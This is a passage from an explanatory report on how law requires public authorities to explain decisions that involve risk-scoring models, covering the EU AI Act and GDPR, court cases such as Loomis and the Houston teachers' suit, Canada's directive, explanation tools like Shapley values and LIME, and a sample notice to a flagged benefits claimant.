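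The Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, according to a summary by the law firm DAC Beachcroft (2026). Providers can decide for themselves that some listed systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. Under the Act, this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a model that scores claimants shouldn't qualify.

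### When Article 86 takes effect

Article 86 formally applies already. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk rules. For Annex III systems, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation neither amended nor postponed Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

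In practice, though, Article 86 probably covers no system yet. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A claimant could reasonably reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex and doesn't need Article 6, but another provision counts against this argument.

Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the date of application of Chapter III. The Act applies to organisations that supply or use such a system only if its design changes significantly after that date. For Annex III systems, the date is most naturally read as 2 December 2027, so Article 111(2) would cover every such system in use today. Different parts of Chapter III have different start dates, which makes the wording imprecise, and no court seems to have interpreted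 it. Still, a claimant who asked for an Article 86 explanation this month would have a weak case.

Public authorities that keep an older system unchanged have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act, and private lenders that do the same have no final deadline. The preamble extends the exemption for older systems to new copies of them, so a lender could install an existing product in 2029 and, if its design had not changed, owe no explanation under the Act.

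Offices that update their models may lose the exemption sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change in design. Replacing about 30% of a model's inputs, as Rotterdam did within a few years, looks like a change in design. Refitting the model to newer cases with the same inputs might not count, even though it can change who gets flagged.

Until Article 86 takes effect, a claimant who wants to know how a model produced their score must rely mainly on the GDPR. If an official made the final decision, the claimant will have to show that the official drew strongly on the score. The best evidence would be figures on how often staff depart from the model's recommendation, which usually only the office has.

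## The duty of public authorities to give reasons

The rights in the GDPR and the AI Act apply only when a computer has played some part in a decision. Public authorities also have an older duty, which applies whether or not a computer was involved. When they decide against someone, they must generally give that person a statement of reasons setting out the facts and law behind the decision. A benefits office might write that a claimant has £20,000 in savings and that the limit is £16,000. The duty is harder to meet if the decision rests on a model's high score for the claimant and nobody can explain the score.

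### What reasons are for

Having to write the letter about savings makes the official find the bank statement and check the limit before refusing. Strandburg calls this the "show your work" phenomenon in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*. People who have to explain their reasoning notice the gaps in it, and they take more care if outsiders will read the explanation.

The letter also lets the claimant contest the decision. She can reply that the account belongs to her mother, which she would not know to say if the letter said only that she was ineligible. If the office rejects her reply, a court can compare the stated reason with the evidence and the law.

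*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) traces the American version of the duty partly to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about welfare payments. The US Supreme Court held that a decision-maker should state the reasons for a decision and indicate the evidence behind it, but need not write a full legal opinion.

Strandburg adds that in a democracy an authority's power comes from the people subject to it, and that an authority that gives them no reasons treats them as objects to be administered. A claimant could therefore have a grievance about an unexplained refusal even if the refusal was correct.

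### The case that an unreadable model is lawful

Coglianese and Lehr argue that a model's inscrutability is no legal barrier to its use by American federal agencies. They distinguish fishbowl transparency, which lets the public see what government does, from reasoned transparency, which requires government to explain why it did it. Open meetings and freedom-of-information requests provide fishbowl transparency. An office that published its whole model file would be completely transparent in this sense, but a claimant could study the file and still not learn why the office refused her claim.

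They consider secrecy a familiar problem with known remedies. An agency can write disclosure into its contract with a vendor, or a judge can examine the vendor's secrets in private. They argue that learned models pose a new threat to reasoned transparency, but that the law requires less of it than people suppose. Agencies won more than 90% of the 64 cases since 1982 in which the Supreme Court considered whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. Courts are especially deferential about technical predictions.

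Federal agencies also don't have to explain why they choose to inspect or investigate someone, although courts can intervene if the choice is discriminatory. Most of the models in the earlier sections are used to make this kind of choice. A federal agency with a model like Rotterdam's would not have to give people reasons for investigating them. It would have to give reasons only if it then imposed a penalty, and those reasons would concern what the investigators had found.

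For their argument, Coglianese and Lehr take the harder case, in which the model's output is the sole justification for a decision about a person. They think an agency would probably satisfy the constitutional requirement of fair procedure by disclosing:

- what the model predicts, and the measure of error that training minimised
- the data it holds about the person, so that they can correct mistakes
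- how often the model is wrong on cases it was not trained on
- the results of checks that the software ran correctly, such as the cryptographic proofs described earlier

The list leaves out the facts that counted against the person. Coglianese and Lehr compare the model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a business for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that someone used it properly, but doesn't have to explain how it works.

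Their main precedent is *Alaska v. Lubchenco*, a 2011 case. A federal agency had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered, using a statistical model that estimated a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska objected that the agency had picked one model arbitrarily from many. The court upheld the listing because independent scientists had reviewed the model and nobody had proposed a better method. It didn't ask for the underlying data or examine why the model performed well.

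That precedent supports the argument well for policy decisions. The listing concerned a whole population of whales, so a well-tested forecast for the population was a good reason for it. A decision about one person is different, and the thermometer comparison leaves out that difference. A reading of 12°C in a refrigerator is itself the violation, whereas a high risk score shows only that people with similar records often turned out to be ineligible.

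If a model refuses 10,000 people and 90% of its refusals are right, 1,000 people are wrongly refused. Each of them would receive their data, the error rate and proof that the software worked. Those with a mistake in their data could correct it, while the rest would know that one refusal in ten was wrong but have nothing specific to dispute.

Coglianese and Lehr imagine that the third letter of a taxpayer's surname helps to predict fraud. An agency that used this pattern could have a lawful aim, correct data, a low error rate and working software. In their view, an agency doesn't have to show that an input causes the outcome. Yet a judge seems very unlikely to accept "the third letter of your surname is K" as a reason to refuse a refund, and the surname would not appear as a reason in the disclosures on the list.

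Coglianese and Lehr also expect the error rate to cause few difficulties, because agencies adopt machine learning for its accuracy. The European evidence is less reassuring, since Amsterdam's model barely outperformed the city's caseworkers. If courts insisted on good evidence of accuracy, Coglianese and Lehr's standard might stop more systems than they expect.

### What unreadable criteria cost the people who make rules

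Strandburg points out that the people who run a decision system need explanations from one another, although the debate about explanations usually concerns what to tell the affected person. A legislature sets the aims, an agency turns them into criteria, and caseworkers apply the criteria to thousands of people. If nobody can explain the criteria, the legislature can't easily check that they serve its aims, and the caseworkers can't tell when to depart from them.

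An agency can still explain much about a learned model in ordinary words. It can say which parts of the decision it has automated, what outcome the model predicts and why that outcome is a fair substitute for what the agency cares about. It can list the inputs and tell caseworkers how to combine the score with other evidence. It can also keep a record of where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests. Strandburg would require agencies to publish the description, with no exception for trade secrecy, and to treat the record like the evidence behind any other regulation.

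How the model gets from the inputs to the score remains unexplained, and the main drawback is that nobody can read the rule before it takes effect. Someone who reads "investigate anyone whose income report is more than 20 days late" may immediately think of people who are late because they are in hospital. Reading the 500 trees of a model like Rotterdam's would not bring those people to mind, even if the model penalised them too.

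Strandburg's best example comes from medicine. Researchers trained a neural network to judge which pneumonia patients were at high risk, and it did very well in tests. They also trained a less accurate model that people could read. Doctors noticed that the readable model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was dangerously wrong. Hospitals had routinely sent those patients to intensive care, where they recovered well, and the model had learned from their recoveries. The network was trained on the same data, so it presumably had the same fault.

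Anyone who thought of asthma could have found the fault in the network by changing that one input and watching the predicted risk fall, so Strandburg's claim that the researchers could not have detected it is too strong. But nobody had thought of it. The researchers also worried that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that the readable model hadn't.

The lack of reasons also makes it harder for caseworkers to use a risk score. A police officer can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing why it was chosen, but a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know which factors the recommendation already reflects to decide sensibly whether to depart from it. A caseworker with a risk score is in the judge's position. If a claimant explains that she reported late because of an illness, the caseworker doesn't know whether lateness raised her score, so he can't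 tell how much to discount it.

Strandburg's argument is therefore strongest where cases are unusual, circumstances change or staff are supposed to overrule the model. It is much weaker for a narrow, repetitive task with plenty of reliable outcome data, such as reading handwritten postcodes. Strandburg thinks the public should decide whether an inscrutable model's benefits justify these drawbacks in a given setting. She doesn't propose a general ban, but warns that people may reject such a model for some decisions however well it performs.

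### Whether officials are black boxes too

Defenders of opaque models often reply that nobody can observe an official's thinking either. Coglianese and Lehr, for example, argue that because American courts generally don't investigate administrators' mental processes, they should have little trouble with being unable to examine a model's inner workings.

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the comparison between models and one person's free judgement, because models mostly replace procedures in large organisations. Those organisations adopted written rules, records and appeals because individual judgement is hard to inspect and often biased. Strandburg likewise argues that officials must give reasons because their thinking can't be trusted, and that the law never required them to describe that thinking accurately.

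The letter about savings shows why this reply works. Even if the official refused the claimant out of dislike, she, a tribunal and the official's manager can all check whether her savings are above the limit. The stated reason has to justify the refusal, whatever the official's motive. A score of 0.62 gives them nothing comparable to check. Evidence that the model is usually right may justify the office in using it, but it isn't a reason for refusing this claimant.

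Comparing models with people is more useful when deciding whether a model should replace them. Amsterdam found bias in its caseworkers' decisions as well as in its model's, and an office that rejects a model should examine what it will use instead. The comparison is also a fair response to demands for a complete account of a model's calculation, since no official provides a complete account of their own reasoning.

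Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan concede that learned models can improve how authorities reason about their aims. To train a model, an authority has to choose an explicit outcome to predict, which lets people debate its aim. Traditional rule-making can leave the aim obscure. As an example, they cite research on American housing authorities that gave veterans priority over households with particularly heavy rent burdens, with little explanation of why this served the purpose of housing assistance.

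They also distinguish two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because the authority treats similar people inconsistently, or because its criterion has no good basis. Software largely removes the inconsistency but doesn't fix a bad criterion, as when a coach consistently picks runners by the colour of their shoes.

This is true of all software, including programs that don't use machine learning. When programmers turn written rules into code, they may get the law wrong or settle questions that the legislature left open. The code may also have no way to record an unexpected fact. One American system for allocating home care asked whether a person had any foot problems, and an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

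### What courts have decided

Courts have said much more about secret software than about software too complex to understand. None of the five best-known national cases clearly involved a model that remained unreadable after full disclosure.

| Case | Where the system's rules came from | What people objected to |
|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | A secret formula, apparently not machine learning | Secret weights; use of gender |
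| *Houston Federation of Teachers*, Texas, 2017 | Statistical equations; unclear whether they were machine learning | Secret equations and code |
| AERIUS, Netherlands, 2017 | Scientific formulas chosen by experts | Unpublished data and assumptions |
| BOSCO, Spain, 2025 | Legal conditions written as code | Secret code |
| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa, 2025 | Bank and database checks, apparently hand-written | Wrong refusals and poor means of appeal |

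Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for the sentencing rated him high-risk on all three COMPAS scales, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016). The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison. The trial judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

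Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. An expert witness added that the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or from another state. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. According to Coglianese and Lehr, the court reasoned that the company had published the list of inputs, and that Loomis could check his own answers and his public criminal record.

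That reasoning covers errors in the data but not in the formula. Loomis could confirm that the company had his age right without learning whether it gave age too much weight. The court did bar judges from using such scores to make a sentence longer or shorter. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that judges must also be warned that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high-risk.

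The court also relied on the trial judge's explanation that other factors supported the decision and that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because a judge can give that explanation in almost any case. Coglianese and Lehr offer a better test in a different context. They treat a decision as depending on the algorithm if an official has their own reason for it but acts on that reason only when the algorithm agrees.

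The Houston school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Education Week (2017) reports that these estimates made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and that the district could dismiss teachers based on these evaluations. According to Courthouse News, the district had announced a goal of removing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The company, SAS Institute, refused to show its method to the teachers or the district.

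Nine teachers and their union sued the Houston Independent School District in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas treated the use of private algorithms to dismiss teachers as a new question for the region's federal courts. He refused the district's request to reject the teachers' claim of unfair procedure without a trial. He wrote that without the equations, code and assumptions, the teachers' algorithmic scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge."

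The judge didn't order the company to reveal its secrets, but if secret scores were incompatible with fair procedure, the district would have to stop basing dismissals on them. He rejected a separate claim that using the scores was irrational, so the teachers' remaining complaint was that they couldn't check the scores.

The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial, so there was no final ruling on what teachers must be able to see. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended the use of these scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards. That is the winning side's account, but it suggests how a duty to give reasons can influence what authorities buy.

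The Wisconsin court required only that Loomis be able to check what went into his score, while the Texas judge thought the teachers had a plausible claim to check the calculation too. The different roles of the scores may explain some of this, since Loomis's sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the Wisconsin court apparently didn't rely on that difference when it dealt with secrecy, so the two decisions are hard to reconcile fully.

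**Nitrogen permits in the Netherlands.** AERIUS is software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on protected nature areas, and Dutch authorities used its results to decide on permits. Experts chose its formulas, which describe how pollution spreads. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that people affected by such partly automated decisions risk facing a black box. The responsible ministers must therefore publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise, opponents of a permit can't challenge the calculation and a court can't review it.

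This duty covers more than code. A reader of the AERIUS code could find a number for a cow's emissions but not the study that justified it. The Council's wording would also fit a machine-learning model, whose assumptions include what counts as fraud and which past cases the developer left out. The wording doesn't specify what an authority must do if all this is public and still no one understands the score.

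**Electricity discounts in Spain.** BOSCO is a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, found that BOSCO was rejecting people entitled to the discount, and asked the government for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

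Disclosure is unusually effective here because BOSCO applies conditions that people wrote. A programmer can compare each line of its code with the law and find the mistake. The same order would achieve less for a learned model, because nobody wrote its rules line by line.

An authority can't always disclose the AI systems it uses, either. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* cites a study in which nearly half of 157 AI uses by US federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The US Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency controls, and courts have often treated licensed software as outside the agency's control. The essay proposes making openness a condition of government contracts, much as Coglianese and Lehr suggest. An agency can obtain such a condition far more easily before it signs a contract than after someone has sued.

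South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no other support. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how rules adopted in April 2022 required people to apply online and often treated automated checks of bank accounts and government databases as final. The system could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. People could also appeal only online.

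The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at its start to 5.6 million in 2022. Wits University attributes the fall to the new application process, but the totals don't show how many of the people who stopped receiving the grant were still entitled to it. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks.

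The government appealed. As of 24 August 2026, the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal the next day.

The problem with the grant system could be understood without a theory of machine learning. "You received a deposit" is a clear reason, but a bad one if the deposit was a loan. Publishing the rule would let an applicant see the mistake, but she would also need someone with the power to accept her evidence and change the result.

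These precedents only indirectly help a claimant whose objection is that a model is too complex to understand. The Houston judge's concern about scores that nobody can challenge could apply to a model whose file is public but unreadable. A court could equally follow Wisconsin and decide that access to the inputs is enough. The EU's 2022 passenger-data judgment addresses complexity more directly than any of the five, but it concerns only one surveillance law.

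### Canada's graduated rule

Canada addresses the question through government policy as well as its courts. The federal Treasury Board introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, whether they use hand-written rules or learned models. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact.

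The explanation the department owes depends on the level. At the lowest level, it can publish a general explanation of common results. At the highest levels, it must give an explanation to each person it refuses a benefit or service. The explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria the system used, its output, and the main factors behind the decision.

The last requirement is stricter than American law as Coglianese and Lehr interpret it. A department could not satisfy it with an error rate and proof that the software worked, because neither identifies a factor in the person's case. The directive also does not require individual letters for trivial decisions.

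The directive's weak point is that departments assess their own systems. If a department underestimates the impact of a benefits model, it also owes less explanation to the people who could have shown that the assessment was wrong. The directive also binds only federal institutions, while provinces and cities run much of the country's social assistance.

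## Whether the available explanations satisfy the law

The laws described in the last two sections set four requirements. An explanation must accurately reflect the model that actually scored the person, be understandable to that person, and help them contest the result. A decision against them must also rest on a lawful ground, meaning a fact that the governing law makes relevant. The first three requirements come mainly from the GDPR as the CJEU reads it, and the fourth from the duty to give reasons.

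| What the office sends | True to the model used? | Intelligible? | Useful for contesting? | A lawful ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of a readable model | Yes | Only if short, and with help | Yes, for someone who can calculate | No |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes, if the office names the comparison | Partly; readers easily overlook the comparison | Partly; they show what counted, not what would have changed the result | No |
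| Counterfactual tested on the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for the inputs it names | No |
| Simpler model fitted nearby, as in LIME | Only as far as it fits | Yes | Risky; it may point to the wrong input | No |
| Reasons written by a language model | Not reliably | Yes | Only after someone tests them | Only if an official confirms the facts and the law |
| An official's own findings | They don't describe the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the evidence and the law support them |

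If a model uses tabular data, an office can often meet the first three demands by combining tools, provided it kept the model and the person's record. No description of the model meets the fourth demand.

### Why a correlation is not a legal ground

Suppose an office stops someone's benefit and writes that their claim scored 0.60 because they reported income late, changed address and are under 27. The explanation may be accurate, but under benefits law entitlement depends on facts such as income, savings and who lives in the household, not on whether someone has moved house. The score may justify asking for a bank statement, but it doesn't establish the person's income or savings.

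Late reporting could be a lawful ground for a decision if a rule penalised it, but the official would rely on the rule and the date of the report and wouldn't need the model. A prediction can also be a lawful ground if the law requires one. The American agency that listed the beluga whales had to judge their risk of extinction, so its forecast addressed the legal question. Decisions under benefits law, however, generally depend on a person's actual circumstances, not on a model's predictions about them.

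Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two problems with models that rely on correlations. A model is inscrutable if people can't follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but can't see why those rules should hold. Attributions, counterfactuals and readable models address only the first problem. People usually deal with the second by telling themselves a story about why a rule makes sense.

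Such stories are too easy to make up. In a well-known demonstration of LIME, an image model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. We can explain this by saying that wolves live in snowy places, but a similar story would have seemed just as convincing if the huskies had been in the snow. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal it was and had to look it up. Other patterns are strange. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that they were people who make active choices, which may be true, but the correlation doesn't show it.

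Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. They write only about private companies. Such records could help a benefits office justify using a model to choose whom to check, but they couldn't justify stopping a particular person's benefit. Huang and Grote likewise distinguish justifying the use of a model from contesting a single decision. Developers and authorities have to show that the model is reliable overall, which ordinary people can't be expected to assess.

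### Selection and entitlement

An office can meet the fourth demand by using the model only to choose which claims to check. An official then asks for a bank statement, finds savings above the limit and refuses the claim for that reason. The refusal would be just as sound if the office had picked the claim by lottery. A simple test is to delete the score from the file and see whether the remaining reasons still support the decision.

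The selection itself still needs a legal basis. The office must have the power to check claims and must not discriminate in choosing them, but it doesn't have to show that the person did anything wrong. This is easy to accept when the person only has to send in a payslip, but much harder when the check means a home search or a suspended payment, because the person has then already lost privacy or income due to a score.

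The separation also fails if officials merely confirm what the model suggests. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-input scorecard, 70% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much they relied on the scorecard, since they might have made many of the same decisions without it. To measure reliance, an office would have to compare officials who see the score with officials who don't. DWP tries to prevent such reliance by not telling its staff the score.

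Even when every decision has a sound reason, the choice of whom to apply that reason to can be unfair. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, imagine a judge who justifies harsh sentences for Black defendants by their lack of remorse, but never uses that reason against white defendants. A benefits model could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. If it selects mostly young people for checks, each of them may receive a letter about a real overpayment, while older people with similar overpayments hear nothing. Somebody would have to compare the groups to discover this, because no single letter would reveal it.

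### A notice for the person the small model flags

The person with all three traits in the small welfare model scores 0.60, and the office flags anyone above 0.40. An office that used the model only for selection could send this notice, with the legal provision filled in:

1. We have selected your claim for a check under [provision]. We have not found anything wrong, and we will keep paying you during the check.
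2. A computer model gave your claim a risk score of 0.60. We check every claim that scores above 0.40.
3. The model used three facts from our records: you reported your income late in May, you changed address in June, and you are under 27.
4. We selected you because you both reported late and changed address. If our records had shown only one of these, we would not have selected you. Your age raised your score by 0.05 but did not affect the selection.
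5. If any of these facts is wrong, tell us by 15 January. We will correct it, recalculate your score and cancel the check if the score is 0.40 or less.
6. Otherwise, please send us your bank statements for April to June. An official will use them, and not the score, to decide whether we paid you the right amount.
7. If the official changes your benefit, we will send you a decision that sets out the facts, the law and how to appeal.

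Line 1 gives the lawful ground for the check, the only decision the office has made so far. If the office suspended payments instead, it would also have to give reasons for that decision, and a score wouldn't provide them.

Lines 2 and 3 meet the first demand only if the office takes the score and the facts from its log of the run, because its records may have changed since the run. Line 3 mentions age, although age didn't affect the selection, because people must be able to understand which of their data the office used. Someone who thinks the office shouldn't use age at all also needs to know that it did.

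Line 4 required three extra runs of the model, each with one fact changed. Line 5 lets the person use that information. Lines 6 and 7 leave entitlement for an official to decide, and the official will need a lawful ground for any change.

The notice gets worse if the office replaces lines 3 and 4 with the output of a single tool. An attribution might read: "The average score is 0.33. Your change of address added 0.22 and your late report added 0.03." If the person had in fact reported on time, she might not bother to dispute the office's error because it added only 0.03, although correcting it would cancel the check. If the office compared her with other flagged people instead, the tool would attribute the whole difference in score to her age. She might then complain of age discrimination in a selection that her age didn't affect.

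A single counterfactual would be easier to understand: "If you had reported on time, we would not have selected you." But it wouldn't help her find a mistake in her address or learn that the model used her age.

The formula contains everything in line 4, and an adviser could work it out in a few minutes. Most claimants would learn little from the formula, and the CJEU has held that a complex formula isn't enough by itself. The office could attach it to the notice for anyone who wants it. The office might worry that fraudsters would learn from line 4 to hide a change of address, but in the EU it could leave the line out only if legislation allowed it.

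For a model like Rotterdam's, line 3 would have to list 315 inputs, and line 4 could have many correct versions. Selbst and Barocas point out that when many inputs each contribute a little, a full list is as hard to understand as the model, while a shorter one is arbitrary. An office can still make true statements about such a model, but choosing ones that a person can understand and use is much harder.

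### Whether after-the-fact explanations are fool's gold

Babic and Cohen argue that tools such as LIME and SHAP offer "fool's gold". They compare these tools to a court clerk explaining to a prisoner why the judge refused him parole. The clerk doesn't know what the judge was thinking, but looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that this was the reason. The explanation fits the cases, but good behaviour or volunteering might fit them too, and so would wearing a blue T-shirt if everyone who got parole had worn one.

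Their main example is an invented law school that admits applicants using a neural network with two inputs, college grades and an admission test. To explain a rejection, the school draws a straight line that follows the network's curved boundary near one applicant. The line can't match the curve everywhere, because if it did, the school could use the line instead of the network. An applicant with a test score of 175 who relied on a line drawn for more typical applicants would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires 3.4. If the school draws a new line for each applicant, two people who compare their letters may find the rule in one contradicts the result in the other.

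This argument is strong against presenting an approximation as the rule, but weaker against a statement tested on the model itself. The clerk can't ask the judge to decide the case again with a diploma added to the file, but an office can rerun a model with that change. Line 4 of the notice describes what the model does rather than a pattern that fits its outputs. Exact Shapley values also come from running the model, although Babic and Cohen put SHAP in the same category as LIME. These values mislead when people treat them as a rule for other cases or as advice.

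Babic and Cohen also consider a reply from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. She argues that people need a decision to be justifiable under the rules of their community, so a bank may justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the case, even if that reason didn't produce the refusal. Mathilde Cohen has similarly argued that the law rarely requires judges to report their actual reasons. Babic and Cohen answer that people need the actual reason to plan what to do next. For example, a pilot flying behind another has to know why the leader really slowed down to predict when it will happen again. They add that the law excuses judges because people often don't know their own motives, and that this excuse doesn't apply to a model whose workings anyone can read.

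Hadfield's view is right for an official's refusal, where a true and legally sufficient reason is usually enough, whatever the official's private motive. But when an office explains a score under the GDPR, it has to describe the procedure it actually applied, as Babic and Cohen would want. If it scored someone on their address, it can't explain the score by their savings, even if the savings would justify a refusal.

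Babic and Cohen want offices to use a model that people can read unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. In their invented data on 150 applicants, the readable model makes nine mistakes and the opaque network makes six. For some decisions, such as sentencing or the allocation of donated organs, they would accept a less accurate model so that people can see the real reasons.

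### How much understanding the law requires

The laws in force don't require complete understanding, though critics object that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than other decision-making. Huang and Grote cite arguments that such a right requires more transparency than people expect of public policy or even of good scientific practice.

American credit law is a good example, because lenders have worked with it for decades. According to O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually considered and include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor affected the application, and the rules suggest that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

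One method the rules accept is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. This method is a kind of attribution, so it can have the same weakness as the attribution in the notice. A lender could comply and still put the mistake that changed the decision at the bottom of the list.

The rules still require accuracy. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces them, warned lenders that they couldn't excuse noncompliance by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. It added that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough, which is close to Babic and Cohen's objection to LIME.

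O'Shaughnessy reports disagreement about whether these notices do any good. Some analysts say they rarely help the people who receive them, but an officer at one lender said the rule makes developers ask whether they are comfortable telling the world what they rely on. If so, the rule may improve the choice of inputs even when nobody learns much from the notice.

### Whether people notice mistakes

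An explanation can be true and short and still not help anyone notice an error. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In the main comparison, the model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw its predictions with or without its weights. The predictions were identical, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

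People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

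Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned for people who received no warning. A message pointing out the unusual layout improved estimates and left no significant difference between the two groups.

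The participants were members of the public pricing flats, so the results may not apply to trained caseworkers. But the results suggest that a benefits office shouldn't assume a caseworker who can see the formula will notice that a claimant reported late because she was in hospital. The office could ask caseworkers to record their own view of a file before they see the score, and have the software mark unusual files.

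The experiments aren't evidence against readable models in general, since the researchers could design the test flat because they had read the weights and seen that extra bathrooms would mislead the model. An auditor with time to look for such cases can use a formula this way, but a person working through a list of files might not.

Professionals can also add something that a model lacks. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which some child-protection workers could see a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Those who saw it chose more vulnerable children, though they didn't investigate more of the children with the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers didn't investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers couldn't see the score and 0.1 above when they could. *Man and machine* describes a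 study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they made better use of details in the case reports that the algorithm didn't have.

Both studies tested scores or recommendations, not explanations. They support letting officials look beyond the model, but they don't show whether a notice like the one above would help a claimant win an appeal. To find out, an office could send different versions of the notice to people at random and record how often each version led someone to find a real error.

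### Checking reasons against the statute

A computer can also check the notice explaining a decision instead of the model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system built to do this for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or stops this benefit, it must send a notice giving the legal basis for its decision. The system tests whether the stated reason could justify the outcome under the programme's rules.

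First, a language model translates each rule into a logical statement, such as "if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible". It then translates the county's explanation the same way. A separate program, called a solver, checks whether the rules, the explanation, the facts of the case and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it lists a small set of rules involved in the conflict.

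In one case, San Diego County stopped a single man's benefit because his monthly income of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit the system used. The solver found no contradiction. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule.

They repeated this with 50 cases from published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case had a second version with the outcome reversed. The system judged 97.7% of the 100 versions correctly. It was worse at identifying the right rule. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right rules it found with the share of its answers that were right, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

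The reversed cases were easy to catch, because hardly any county would approve a claim on the grounds that the income was too high. Errors in real notices tend to be subtler. The San Diego decision mentions two income limits, $1,354 for most single people and $2,082 for those in a special category. The man's income was over both, but for someone with $1,700 a month the result would depend on which limit applied, and a notice that read only "your income exceeds the limit" wouldn't show whether the county had used the right one.

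Each test case also involved only one rule, while real decisions often involve several, along with judgements that are hard to write as logic. No agency has used the system yet. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a failed check means that the explanation doesn't justify the decision, not that the decision was wrong. The solver also doesn't verify the facts it is given, so the explanation could still have passed if the county had got the man's income wrong.

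Even so, such a check would suit the fourth demand better than any tool that describes a model, because it compares the stated reason with the law. It couldn't test a refusal based only on a risk score, since benefit rules don't set a limit on risk scores.
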